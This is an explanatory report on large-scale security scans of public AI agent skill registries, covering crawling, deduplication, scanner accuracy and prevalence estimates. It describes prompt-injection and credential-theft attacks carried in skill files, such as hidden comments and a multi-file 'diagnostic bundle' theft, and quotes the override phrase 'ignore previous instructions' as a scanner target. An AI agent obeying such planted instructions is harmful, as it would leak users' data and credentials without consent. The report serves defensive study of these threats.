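# Large-scale security scans of public agent skill collections

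## What agent skills are and what a security scan of them measures

An agent skill is a folder of files that extends an AI agent, a language model that can run commands, read files and call web services. The folder holds an instruction file named SKILL.md, written in ordinary language, and often some scripts and reference documents. With a suitable skill, an agent can fill in PDF forms or deploy a website the way a particular team does it, without anyone retraining the model. People share skills in public collections, and since December 2025 researchers and security companies have crawled these collections to find out what share of the skills are dangerous. Their estimates range from about 0.1% to nearly half, in large part because they define "dangerous" differently.

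### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

The format is loose. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public document that defines it, SKILL.md must open with a header that gives a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. Below the header the author may write anything. Here is a complete and harmless SKILL.md, from a folder that also contains a short Python script:

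```
---
name: notes-backup
description: Makes a dated zip archive of the user's notes. Use when the user asks to back up notes.
---
1. If it is unclear which folder holds the notes, ask.
2. Run scripts/backup.py on that folder.
3. Tell the user where the archive is and how big it is.
```

The agent loads this folder in three stages. At startup, it loads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. When the user asks for a backup, the model matches the request to the description and reads the rest of SKILL.md. The agent runs the script only at step 2, and according to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for the company's Claude models, it does so without loading the code, so only the output reaches the model. If backup.py did something besides make an archive, a model that just followed the steps would have no reason to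 notice.

The script's access depends on where the agent runs. An operating system normally gives a program the rights of the program that started it, so a script that an agent starts on someone's laptop can open that person's files and use their network connection and saved credentials. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes that installing a skill adds no privileges to the session, but gives the skill authority to direct an agent that already has many.

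Agents can run skills in isolation, but the user often has to turn it on. OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent that people run on their own machines, has its sandbox (a walled-off environment for running code) switched off by default, and OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that commands then run on the host without prompts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, skills have the same network access as any other program on the computer, though developers can opt into the stricter set-ups described in Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. Skills used through Anthropic's programming interface run in a container with no network access. Skill files that pose a serious risk on a laptop can therefore be nearly harmless in a container.

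The optional header field allowed-tools lists tools that the agent may use without asking first. In at least one major agent, every other tool stays callable, so the field does not restrict what the skill can use. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,061 skills with readable headers and found that 770 declared any tools in this field. Of those 770, 457 understated what their files could do, so a scan has to look at the files.

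### Where skills live, and how the scans began

A registry is a public site where users find skills. ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, stores the skill files itself, and each publication creates a new version that nobody can alter afterwards, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*. Three other registries, skills.sh, skillsmp.com and skills.rest, are indexes of skills whose files stay in their authors' repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. skills.sh's *Frequently Asked Questions* directs complaints about a skill to its GitHub repository. SkillsMP's *Agent Skills Marketplace* describes a scraper that regularly syncs with GitHub and leaves out repositories with fewer than two stars, GitHub's form of bookmark.

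ClawHub can block a bad skill from download, whereas an index can only remove the listing, which leaves the repository online. An author can also rewrite an indexed skill the day after a scan without changing its name or link. Registries also differ in how they screen skills, and outside accounts of that screening do not always agree. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists three scanners each for ClawHub and skills.sh and none for skillsmp.com, while Pandey and colleagues cite skillsmp.com's documentation as describing automated scanning at install time.

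Anthropic launched skills on 16 October 2025 with *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (Anthropic, 2025) and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported the first large scan, which was based on a crawl made that same month and flagged 26.1% of skills as vulnerable. An overlapping team crawled again in January 2026, and *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. News broke in February of ClawHavoc, a campaign that had put hundreds of malicious skills on the ClawHub registry. ClawHub then added screening by the malware-checking service VirusTotal and by a scanner called ClawScan. In an analysis covering February to May, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious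 skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

By the middle of the year, researchers had begun to examine the scanners themselves. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) measured how much three scanners agree, and in November Yang and colleagues tested six on skills with known labels.

The collections grew quickly. SkillsMP's front page showed 35,530 skills in December 2025. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put the site's total at over 546,000 in March 2026, and Yang and colleagues put it at more than four million skill files by November. The rate that a scan reports therefore applies only to its snapshot, the set of skills that one study collected at one time.

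### Four harms that scans look for

Suppose the backup skill above gains a cloud option. Its script now uploads files and reads an API key, the secret string that identifies an account to a web service. This skill could introduce each of the four usual harms.

Data exfiltration means sending a user's data to an outside party without permission. The backup skill would do this if its script sent the API key to the skill author's server.

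Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow instructions its user did not give or want. For example, a comment in SKILL.md that is hidden when a browser formats the page could direct the agent to add the user's password file to the archive without telling the user. Someone other than the user wrote every instruction in SKILL.md, so whether one counts as injection depends on whether the user wants it followed. Scanners can misjudge this. Yang and colleagues describe a skill that told the agent not to ask permission before moving on to phase 3 of a pipeline. This was what the skill was meant to do, but a scanner flagged it as an attempt to get around permission checks.

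A skill has excessive permissions when it takes more access than its task needs. For example, a skill that zips one folder needs read access to that folder. If it has the agent run its script with administrator rights, its permissions are excessive, even if the script never uses those rights. *Agent Skills in the Wild* has a related category, privilege escalation, for patterns that raise access beyond a skill's stated purpose.

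The last harm comes from unsafe scripts. For example, backup.py might download the newest version of a compression program from a web address each time it runs, then execute that program without checking it. Nothing goes wrong until somebody takes over the address. Liu, Wang and colleagues classify such cases as supply chain risks, along with dependencies with no specified version.

Exfiltration and injection are harmful actions a skill takes against its user. Excessive permissions and unsafe scripts are weaknesses that may exist for years without hurting anyone. A scan that reports all four as a single percentage combines harmful actions with weaknesses that only make harm possible.

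### Could it cause harm, did the author mean it, and was anyone hurt?

The cloud backup skill could leak a secret, as could any program that reads secrets and connects to the network, whatever its author intended. Scans use "vulnerable" in a broad sense that covers any skill with this kind of pattern.

The main evidence of whether the author intended harm is where the script sends the key. Sending it to the storage company that issued it is an ordinary login. If the script sends it to a server the author controls and SKILL.md doesn't mention this, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. A script that copies the whole home folder, including key files, to public online storage is dangerous and foolish, but probably not malicious. A skill counts as confirmed malicious when someone has observed its behaviour or reviewed it and judged the harm intentional.

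A scan of a skill's files doesn't show whether anyone was harmed. For harm to occur, someone must have installed the skill and run it with a real key, and the key must have reached someone who should not have it. A careless skill with thousands of users may therefore have leaked many keys and done more harm than a malicious skill that nobody used.

Harmless and malicious skills can look very similar. Wang and colleagues describe a skill that offers to prepare a "diagnostic bundle" for troubleshooting but steals credentials through steps split across three files, so the theft isn't evident from any one of them. SKILL.md contains instructions to assemble the bundle, a configuration file contains a command that copies the user's Amazon cloud credentials into it, and a third file uploads the result to a remote server. Yang and colleagues report that a scanner wrongly blocked a skill for making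 phone calls because it sent its API key to the phone service that had issued the key. In their sample of wrongly blocked skills, access to credentials or local settings accounted for 36% of the findings they examined.

Published scans measure different things, and sometimes the difference is not made clear. Liu, Wang and colleagues use "vulnerability" for deliberate malice, negligent code and patterns that merely could enable harm, and they write that their detection cannot reliably tell these apart. Their 26.1% figure therefore describes what skills could do. Liu, Chen and colleagues' count of 157 skills concerns intent, since that study required both a harmful behaviour, such as credential theft, and an implementation that pointed to deliberate abuse, but like the 26.1% figure it is not a count of victims.

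Pandey and colleagues measured capability and intent separately on the same 6,309 listings. They rated 1,621 as having high or critical exposure, a score for how much a skill could reach and how far an agent would amplify it. Only 315 of those were also judged malicious or suspicious, and the other 1,306, about four in five, looked benign in intent. A scan for dangerous capability would therefore have flagged very different skills in this collection than a scan for malice, even if both were accurate.

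Reviewers can disagree about whether a skill is malicious even when they consider only its author's intent. Yang and colleagues call a skill malicious if its author meant to compromise the user, suspicious if the intent is unclear, risky if the intent is legitimate but the behaviour could do damage, and benign otherwise. When they applied this scheme to the 157 skills already confirmed as malicious, they upheld that label for 95.

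### Measuring how well a scanner does

A scanner is a program that inspects a skill and reports signs of risk, and a flagged skill is one on which it raised an alert, rightly or wrongly. Take 100 invented skills, 10 of them malicious:

| | Malicious | Not malicious | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious, here 8 of 17 (47%). Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags, here 8 of 10 (80%). Specificity is the share of harmless skills that the scanner does not flag, here 81 of 90 (90%). The false positive rate is one minus specificity, here 10%. Prevalence, the share of the collection that is malicious, is 10%, although the scanner flagged 17%.

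Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what luck would produce. Treat the scanner as one rater and a human reviewer, whose judgements fill the table's columns, as the other. They agree on 8 + 81 = 89 skills. But two raters who flagged 17% and 10% of skills at random would agree anyway on 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.90 = 76.4% of them. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be:

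(0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.53

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A scanner that flagged nothing would agree with the reviewer on 90 of the 100 skills but have a kappa of 0. Liu, Wang and colleagues report nearly the same raw agreement, 89.2%, between an automatic sorting of skills by purpose and human labels, but kappa there is 0.86 because two raters choosing among eight categories seldom agree by chance.

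Precision is the easiest of these figures to misread, because it depends on how common malicious skills are in the test. In tests by Yang and colleagues, where six in ten skills were malicious, Cisco's skill-scanner running with the language model Qwen3.6 had 88.9% precision, 95.1% recall and a 17.8% false positive rate. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be about 5% in a registry where one skill in a hundred is malicious.

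### The steps of a scan

1. Choose the registries and crawl them. This produces the snapshot.
2. Clean the snapshot by removing copies and empty placeholders, and record the listings whose files have disappeared. What remains is the denominator of every later percentage.
3. Run a scanner over each SKILL.md and its scripts. Many scanners combine fixed rules, such as a search for commands that download and run code, with a language model that reads the text.
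4. Establish intent for the flagged skills. Researchers run them in an isolated container with fake credentials and watch whether the credentials leave, read them by hand, or look for code, servers and accounts that tie several skills to one actor.
5. Check the result against human judgement, including on skills that the scanner passed. Pandey and colleagues read every file of 140 listings drawn at random from those with a benign verdict and found no missed threat, which puts the miss rate in that group below about 2.1% with 95% confidence.
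6. Turn the counts into a prevalence figure, correcting for the scanner's errors and naming the property counted.
7. Find out how many people installed the dangerous skills, and scan again later, since authors change their files.

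## Collecting the skills: crawling, removing duplicates and accounting for what is missing

Researchers set a scan's denominator, the total number of skills it counts, before they check any skill for danger. Three large crawls show how much researchers' choices differ. Two covered the same pair of registries a month apart. The third, *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), combined three registries with a search of GitHub.

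| | Liu, Wang and colleagues | Liu, Chen and colleagues | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | December 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Sources | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory, GitHub |
| Skills collected | 42,447 | 98,380 | 296,389 |
| Removal of duplicates | By file contents and repository address | None described | By file contents |
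| Other exclusions | Deleted repositories, instructions under 10 lines, non-English skills | None described | Unspecified resource limits |
| Skills analysed | 31,132 | 98,380 | 238,180 |

### Which registries to crawl

The kinds of skills a scan collects depend on the registry. Holzbauer and colleagues found at least one script in 44.1% of ClawHub skills, but in only 11.8% to 15.7% of skills from skills.sh, GitHub and SkillsDirectory, an index that moderates its submissions. They suggest this is because ClawHub serves one agent, OpenClaw.

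The share of skills with scripts matters because scanners flag these skills more often. In the December crawl, scanners flagged 40.6% of skills with scripts and 24.2% of those without. If both rates held everywhere, a scan would flag about 31% of ClawHub skills and 26% to 27% of skills from the other sources, purely because their shares of skills with scripts differ. ClawHub authors also follow the standard layout less closely. On ClawHub, 13.2% of skills with scripts have no scripts folder, compared with about 3% elsewhere, so a scanner that looked only in that folder would miss a larger share of them.

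A few publishers can dominate a collection. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, the average publisher had 4.1 skills on skillsmp.com and 1.7 on ClawHub, so one careless author affects the results more on skillsmp.com. For *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 138,133 distinct skills and found that a single repository supplied 17,284 of them, about one in eight. They therefore report figures per repository as well as per skill, which is sensible for security scans too.

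A figure for a registry may also include skills that the registry does not list. skills.sh adds a skill when somebody installs it with the site's command-line tool and usage reporting is on. Holzbauer and colleagues retrieved 55,366 skills that skills.sh listed, then took another 77,456 skill folders from the same repositories. More than half of the skills they count under skills.sh were therefore not listed on the site.

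### How to list every skill

A crawler needs the address of each skill before it can download it. Some registries list their skills in pages. Each response includes a marker for the start of the next page, and the crawler keeps requesting pages until the list ends. Hu, Shang and Zhang (2026) collected 26,502 ClawHub skills this way up to 18 March 2026 for *Red Skills or Blue Skills?*.

For skillsmp.com, the December and January teams instead used the search function, submitting one alphabetic prefix after another. This method can miss skills whose names begin with a Chinese character, because those names may match no Latin letter. If the site caps the number of results, it also misses any skills past the cap unless the crawler tries longer prefixes (aa, ab and so on).

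Researchers can easily check a crawl by comparing the number of skills it returns with the total that the registry advertises. If a site advertises 35,000 skills and the crawl returns 15,000, they should find out why before going further, even if the site is growing fast. The three registry listings in Holzbauer and colleagues each came to about 91% of the totals they give for 9 March.

Searching GitHub directly finds skills that no registry lists. Agents recognise a skill by the file name SKILL.md, so a crawler can search for that name, but GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per query. Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026), in *GitSkills*, got past this limit by searching one range of file sizes at a time, splitting any range that matched more than 1,000 files and searching again. In July 2026 they retrieved 3,797,117 files from 282,200 repositories, although GitHub estimated about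 349,000 matches.

### How to detect duplicates

The usual way to find exact copies is to compute a hash of each file, a short code that in practice matches another file's only if their contents are identical. By this test, 50.5% of the files that Destefanis and colleagues collected were copies of another file in the set. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, found 14.6% exact copies among 137,470 skills from skillsmp.com, while *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reports 0.52% for the same site in June. The site may have begun to merge copies in between, or the hashes may have covered different files. I know of no published explanation.

 

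One changed word gives a file a new hash. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes a mirrored copy of an Anthropic skill with a single edit, which a comparison of hashes treats as unrelated to the original. To catch such cases, researchers break each text into short overlapping fragments and compute the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of fragments, A and B:

J(A, B) = (fragments in both) / (fragments in either)

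The edited mirror scores about 0.98, where 1 means identical sets. *SkillCenter* counts pairs at 0.8 or above as near-duplicates.

Zhu and colleagues built a more elaborate detector that compares the header, prose and code of each SKILL.md separately. At their strictest threshold, 66.8% of skills had at least one near-copy. They also sorted the 137,470 skills into 56,043 groups and concluded that the collection held about 2.45 listings for each distinct skill. This second estimate is much weaker because they put two skills in the same group if any chain of resemblances connected them. One group contains 61,651 skills, which are almost certainly not all versions of the same skill.

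Discarding near-copies before a security scan is risky. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a malicious copy of a presentation skill that was 98.3% identical to the original. The attacker had added three lines, which made the agent run a script that uploaded the user's files. A crawler that kept only one of the two skills might have discarded the malicious one. It is also a mistake to treat every near-copy of a malicious skill as malicious. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills carrying malware from the ClawHavoc campaign, and most of the skills that closely resembled them lacked the malicious part. Similarity is more useful after the scan, for choosing which other skills to inspect.

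To remove duplicates, a security scan should hash the whole skill folder, because two folders can have the same SKILL.md but different scripts. Names are unreliable identifiers, since *Skills Are Not Islands* found that 58.73% of skills shared a name with another skill, nearly always one with different contents. A repository address also needs the path to the folder, because one repository can hold hundreds of skills.

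The January total of 98,380 is the sum of 25,187 skills from skills.rest and 73,193 from skillsmp.com. Both sites index GitHub, and the December team found that duplicates came mainly from skills listed on both, so the January total probably counts some skills twice.

Removing copies can greatly change a prevalence figure. Suppose a registry has 1,000 listings, of which 50 are identical copies of one malicious skill and the other 950 are distinct and harmless. Then 5% of listings are malicious, but only 1 in 951 distinct skills, or 0.1%. The first figure is closer to what a user browsing the registry would encounter, and the second describes the variety of skills people have written. A scan can report both if it keeps a record of every copy.

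### What the filters remove

Liu, Wang and colleagues crawled 42,447 skills and kept 31,132, losing 11,315. Of those lost, 7,353 (17.3% of the crawl) were in deleted repositories. The other 3,962 were duplicates, skills with short instructions or non-English skills, but they do not report separate counts for these three groups.

The 10-line minimum was meant to remove placeholders, but it would also have removed the notes-backup skill shown earlier, which has three lines of instructions and a working script. A malicious skill can be just as short, since one line is enough to make an agent download and run a program. The share of vulnerable skills stayed between 24.9% and 27.3% for thresholds from 5 to 20 lines, so the filter hardly affects that figure. It could still affect the malware count, because malware is so rare that a handful of short skills could change the count noticeably.

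The team dropped non-English skills to keep its language-model analysis consistent. On ClawHub, such a filter would remove many skills that differ in purpose from the English ones. After excluding skills with unclear functions, Hu and colleagues had 17,499 in English and 3,882 in Chinese. The English skills more often dealt with technical infrastructure, while the Chinese skills more often served a specific purpose such as video generation, social media or finance.

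The number of scripts fell much more sharply than the number of skills, from 54,980 to 3,574. Of the 51,406 removed, 68% were copies of scripts that appeared in several skills, 24% were standard templates and 8% were unrelated repository files such as tests. Examining a shared script once saves work, provided the result is then applied to every skill that contains it. The study later divides 3,574 by 31,132 to report that 11.5% of skills have scripts, but 3,574 is the number of distinct scripts, not the number of skills that contain one.

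Popularity filters reduce the population more sharply. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026), a study of how people write skills, began with 133,149 skills from skills.sh. Requiring 10 weekly downloads left 58,311, requiring at least 8,000 GitHub stars left 5,410, and merging skills with the same name and taking one per repository left 238. These filters are reasonable for studying widely used skills, but they would exclude almost all newly uploaded malware. Pandey and colleagues excluded the most popular skills because they already receive scrutiny, and unused skills because they put nobody at risk.

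### Listed skills whose files are missing

Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21,800 skills listed in the registries' indexes were no longer in their repositories. They also omitted 13,304 SkillsDirectory skills stored in one very large subfolder, and 188 repositories had become private or required a login. From ClawHub, which stores the files itself, they retrieved all 16,755 listed skills. ClawHub may still have removed some skills, since any that disappeared from the list before the crawl would not be counted as missing.

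Some skills appear to be missing only because the crawler failed. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) obtained only 1,520 of 5,128 ClawHub skills. Its log recorded 286 of the failures, and 269 of those skills were available on a second attempt. One cause was code that misread author names containing hyphens. A crawler should therefore retry each failure and record the reason before anyone counts the skill as deleted.

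Genuine deletions can cause survivorship bias, because a crawl collects only the skills that still exist. Registries and authors have good reason to remove malware once somebody finds it, so the missing skills may include the worst ones. For example, the registries removed all 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported, and a later crawl would have missed every one. But people also delete or reorganise repositories for ordinary reasons, and nobody knows what proportion of the missing skills were removed as malware.

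A scan can at least show how much its results depend on the missing skills. In the December crawl, 1,619 of the 31,132 analysed skills, or 5.2%, had patterns that the study rated as high severity. If the 7,353 missing skills had them at twice that rate, the combined figure would be 6.2%, and if half of the missing skills had them, it would be 13.8%. Counts of confirmed malware are far more sensitive to missing skills. If 1% of the 21,800 skills missing from the March crawl were malware, that would be 218 skills, more than the January study confirmed in its whole snapshot.

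Crawling often and keeping the files reduces the problem, because researchers then have copies of skills that later disappear. It also lets them date each removal.

### What no public crawl covers

None of these crawls covers private repositories, skills that companies keep on their own systems, or skills that people send each other directly. Liu, Chen and colleagues also exclude the official collections that agent makers curate. Even a search of all public GitHub is incomplete. Destefanis and colleagues report that the search index omits non-default branches, files of 384 KB or more, inactive repositories and most forks (copies of a repository under another account).

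Company-internal skills could be safer than public ones because strangers cannot upload them, but they could also be written less carefully. Holzbauer and colleagues found only 12 working credentials in their whole collection and suggest that developers take care because they know anyone can read code on GitHub. Developers of internal skills have less reason to be careful, so a low rate of exposed credentials in public skills is weak evidence about private ones.

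## Flagging risky patterns: the survey that found 26.1% of skills vulnerable

Liu, Wang and colleagues ran their own scanner, SkillScan, on the 31,132 skills that remained from their December 2025 crawl, and it flagged 8,126 of them (26.1%). *Scan Before You Install* (2026) cites this figure as the share of skills with "potential vulnerabilities", while Holzbauer and colleagues cite it as the share that contain a vulnerability. The first description is closer to what SkillScan measured.

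### How SkillScan reaches a verdict

SkillScan uses two sets of automatic checks to pick out candidates. A language model then decides which candidates count as vulnerable.

The first set consists of regular expressions, which are templates that match text of a certain form. SkillScan applies them to SKILL.md and to Python, shell and JavaScript files. Three of them, in simplified form, are:

```
os\.environ\[.*\]
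requests\.(post|put).*http[s]?://
curl.*\|.*sh
```

The top line matches Python code that reads an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program. The middle line matches code that sends data to a web address. The bottom line matches a command that downloads a file and immediately runs it. In this simplified form, it would also match a command that pipes a download into `shasum`, a program used to check that a file is genuine. SkillScan also searches the prose in SKILL.md for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and for mentions of sensitive locations, such as the folder that holds a user's login keys.

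The team took four broad categories of risk from existing security frameworks, then read 500 skills to define specific patterns within them. They tuned the expressions on another 300 skills and tested them on 200 they had not yet used. They deliberately kept the expressions broad. On the test skills, the expressions alone had a recall of 91.2% and a precision of 71.4%, so nearly three in ten alerts were wrong.

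The other automatic checks come from LLM-Guard, an open-source library that screens text before it reaches a language model. The team used ten of its checks, including ones for prompt injection, exposed secrets, invisible characters and gibberish that might be encoded code. A skill became a candidate if either the regular expressions or LLM-Guard flagged it.

This produced 12,847 candidates, or 41% of the snapshot. The regular expressions alone flagged 11,575 of them, LLM-Guard alone flagged 1,144, and both flagged only 128. If each tool had flagged the same number of skills at random, the overlap would have been about 478. Liu, Wang and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that the tools complement each other. Overlap below chance suggests that the tools detect different features of a skill, but it doesn't show that both kinds of feature indicate danger. The 26.1% figure depends mostly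 on the regular expressions, since they flagged 91% of the candidates.

The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then read each candidate in full and returned a verdict, the categories that applied, its evidence and a confidence score from 0 to 1. SkillScan accepted a verdict of vulnerable if the confidence was at least 0.6, but required at least 0.8 for the model to overturn a regular-expression match. The team chose unequal thresholds because they preferred false alarms to missed vulnerabilities, and they report that the higher threshold reduced by 23% the number of vulnerable skills that the model wrongly dismissed.

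Suppose a regular expression flags the earlier backup skill, in the version that uploads archives to cloud storage, for reading an API key. If Claude then classifies the skill as vulnerable with a confidence of 0.65, SkillScan flags it. If Claude classifies it as harmless with a confidence of 0.85, SkillScan clears it. But if Claude classifies it as harmless with a confidence of only 0.7, SkillScan still flags it. It is unclear how many of the 26.1% were flagged despite a harmless verdict, because the team also defines a flagged skill as one that the model classified as vulnerable.

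The team left another 1,203 candidates out of the count because their confidence scores were between 0.4 and 0.6. When the team reviewed 50 of these by hand, 22 were vulnerable, 19 were not, and experts disagreed about the other 9, so a score in that range was poor evidence that a skill was safe.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and is several generations old. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report an August 2026 scan that used Claude Opus 5. A current model might sort SkillScan's candidates quite differently. Verdicts also varied when the model stayed the same. Across 200 skills, 11 verdicts changed between identical runs and 18 changed when the team reworded the prompt.

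A better language model helps only if the scanner lets it correct the rules' findings. Yang and colleagues explain that the model in Cisco's skill-scanner can add findings or raise their severity but cannot remove findings from rules. SkillScan allows removal, which raised precision on the test skills from 71.4% to 86.7% but lowered recall from 91.2% to 82.5%.

In the final test, SkillScan caught 52 of 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137. Of the 11 it missed, five assembled a web address from several pieces of text, so no expression could match the complete address. Four described harmful actions in innocent-sounding language, and two ran harmful code only under certain conditions.

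Two security researchers had labelled the test skills without seeing SkillScan's results, and they agreed well with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83). But they worked from the same list of patterns as SkillScan, so the 86.7% precision means that experts usually agreed a risky pattern was present, not that the flagged skills were exploitable or intended to cause harm.

### The 14 patterns and how common they are

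The table uses the same codes as Liu, Wang and colleagues. The last column shows the number of matches in a sample of 1,218 skills.

| Category | Pattern | What it covers | Severity | Skills in sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | Instruction override (P1) | Commands to ignore limits set by the user or system | High | 23 |
| Prompt injection | Hidden instructions (P2) | Commands in comments, markup or invisible characters | High | 31 |
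| Prompt injection | Exfiltration commands (P3) | Instructions to send the agent's context to an outside party | High | 18 |
| Prompt injection | Behaviour manipulation (P4) | Wording that subtly steers the agent's decisions | Medium | 26 |
| Data exfiltration | External transmission (E1) | Code that sends data to a fixed outside address | Medium | 89 |
| Data exfiltration | Environment variable harvesting (E2) | Code that collects keys and secrets from environment variables | High | 127 |
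| Data exfiltration | File system enumeration (E3) | Code that searches folders for sensitive files | Medium | 68 |
| Data exfiltration | Context leakage (E4) | Code that sends the agent's conversation to an outside service | High | 28 |
| Privilege escalation | Excessive permissions (PE1) | Requests for more access than the skill's purpose needs | Low | 94 |
| Privilege escalation | Sudo or root execution (PE2) | Use of administrator rights without justification | Medium | 41 |
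| Privilege escalation | Credential access (PE3) | Code that reads tokens, keys or password stores | High | 52 |
| Supply chain | Unpinned dependencies (SC1) | Reliance on outside packages with no fixed version | Low | 156 |
| Supply chain | External script fetching (SC2) | Code that downloads and runs a script from the web | High | 67 |
| Supply chain | Obfuscated code (SC3) | Code made deliberately hard to read | High | 55 |

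The sample counts do not give the prevalence of each pattern, because the team deliberately included extra skills with scripts and extra examples of rare vulnerabilities. For the full snapshot, they give figures by category:

| Category | Flagged skills | Share of 31,132 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data exfiltration | 4,133 | 13.3% |
| Privilege escalation | 3,671 | 11.8% |
| Supply chain | 2,296 | 7.4% |
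| Prompt injection | 209 | 0.7% |
| Any of the four | 8,126 | 26.1% |

The shares of the four categories add up to more than 26.1% because one skill can fall into several. They also depend on where the team drew the boundaries. SkillScan classifies a script that reads an Amazon cloud key from an environment variable as data exfiltration, but one that reads the same key from a file as privilege escalation. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a judgement call, so the gap between the two categories, 13.3% and 11.8%, may not mean much.

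The figure for prompt injection is the most doubtful. SkillScan found it in 209 of the 31,132 skills in the snapshot, or 0.7%. Human labellers found it in 37 of the 200 test skills, or 18.5%, which is about 26 times the snapshot's rate. For the other three categories, the test set's rate was at most twice the snapshot's. SkillScan caught 78.4% of the prompt injections in the test set, or about 29 skills. A set of 200 skills is unlikely to include 29 of the 209 unless the team selected for prompt injection in a way they don't describe. If they didn't, the 0.7% figure may be much too low.

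Liu, Wang and colleagues report that 3,594 of the flagged skills fall into two or more categories, which is arithmetically impossible given their other totals. The four category counts add up to 10,309, which is 2,183 more than the number of flagged skills. Each skill in two or more categories adds at least one to this excess, so there can be at most 2,183 such skills. The same check works for any scan that sorts skills into overlapping categories and publishes these totals.

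### What a match means

The backup skill could upload its archive with two lines of Python:

```
key = os.environ["STORAGE_KEY"]
requests.post("https://api.storage.example/files", headers={"Authorization": key}, data=archive)
```

Both lines match SkillScan's regular expressions, even though they perform an ordinary login. Developers keep keys in environment variables because anyone who downloads the skill could read keys written into the code. In their later study of malicious skills, Liu, Chen and colleagues say access to environment variables "may be ordinary configuration".

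Kassis and colleagues met this problem in a library of 163 scientific skills they maintain. A third-party scanner reported 34 critical findings, 28 of them from three rules that flag packages that both read an environment variable and make a network call. Eight of the 11 skills with critical findings named the key they needed in their headers. The maintainers had checked the 33 critical findings from an earlier scan and concluded that none was a real threat. They have an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible because many scientific databases require a key.

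SkillScan used Claude to remove such cases, but some of the published examples suggest that it missed some. The team's example of external transmission is a script from a real skill that sends monitoring alerts to a web address. The definition refers to fixed addresses and a lack of consent, but this script takes the address from its configuration, so the user may have chosen it.

A risky pattern can matter even when the skill's author is honest. *Scan Before You Install* points out that a weakness in a well-meant skill can let untrusted content, such as a web page, decide what the agent does. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that registries should block dangerous patterns, such as commands that download and run code, whatever the author intended. A broad count like theirs is reasonable for a registry that wants a list of skills to review, but 26.1% is far too high as an estimate of how likely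 a skill is to be malicious.

### Is 5.2% of the snapshot "likely malicious"?

The team also sorted flagged skills by the most severe pattern in each:

| Severity | Skills | Share of snapshot | The team's reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 1,619 | 5.2% | Likely malicious |
| Medium | 2,522 | 8.1% | Ambiguous intent |
| Low only | 3,985 | 12.8% | Likely negligent |

About half of the flagged skills therefore had only low-severity patterns, such as dependencies with no fixed version. The "likely malicious" label for the 5.2% is much less reliable, because the taxonomy assigns each pattern a fixed severity, regardless of what the skill uses it for. Claude could reject a match, but once it accepted one for credential access, that counted as high severity even if the skill only read its own token.

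The team gives two examples of high-severity patterns from real skills. One is a script that loads access tokens for services including Google's. The other is a set of installation instructions to download and run setup scripts, including the one for Google's cloud tools. Neither looks like an attack. The more alarming examples, such as an unreadable program that steals credentials, are illustrations that the team wrote.

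Manual review gives better evidence of intent. Liu, Wang and colleagues selected the 87 highest-risk skills, each of which had a high-severity pattern, a confidence score of at least 0.8 and findings in at least two categories. Reviewers found clear signs of malice in 23 of them (26.4%), including obfuscation, deceptive names and data transfers to attacker-controlled domains. The other 64 did dangerous things that could have been careless or malicious.

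If the same proportion of all 1,619 high-severity skills were malicious, the total would be about 428, or 1.4% of the snapshot. The true figure is probably lower, because the reviewers started with the skills that looked worst. It could still be higher than 23, because the reviewers may have missed well-disguised attacks and did not examine the other 1,532 high-severity skills in this way.

The follow-up crawl of the same two registries a month later confirmed only 0.16% of skills as malicious. That study required evidence from running each skill, so it would have missed attacks that stayed inactive during the test. Even so, the malicious skills it missed would have to outnumber the ones it confirmed by more than 30 to one to bring the rate up to the survey's 5.2%.

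SkillScan also rates some patterns too low. It classes behaviour manipulation and external transmission as medium severity, with ambiguous intent. In the skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious, these two patterns account for 205 of 632 labelled vulnerabilities. One actor produced more than half of those skills, so the proportion partly reflects that actor's habits, but the patterns are clearly common in real attacks. The later study raised external transmission to high severity. It also reused some codes for different patterns. SC1 changed from unpinned dependencies to command injection, and E4 from context leakage to network reconnaissance, so comparisons between the two studies need to use the patterns' names and definitions rather than their codes.

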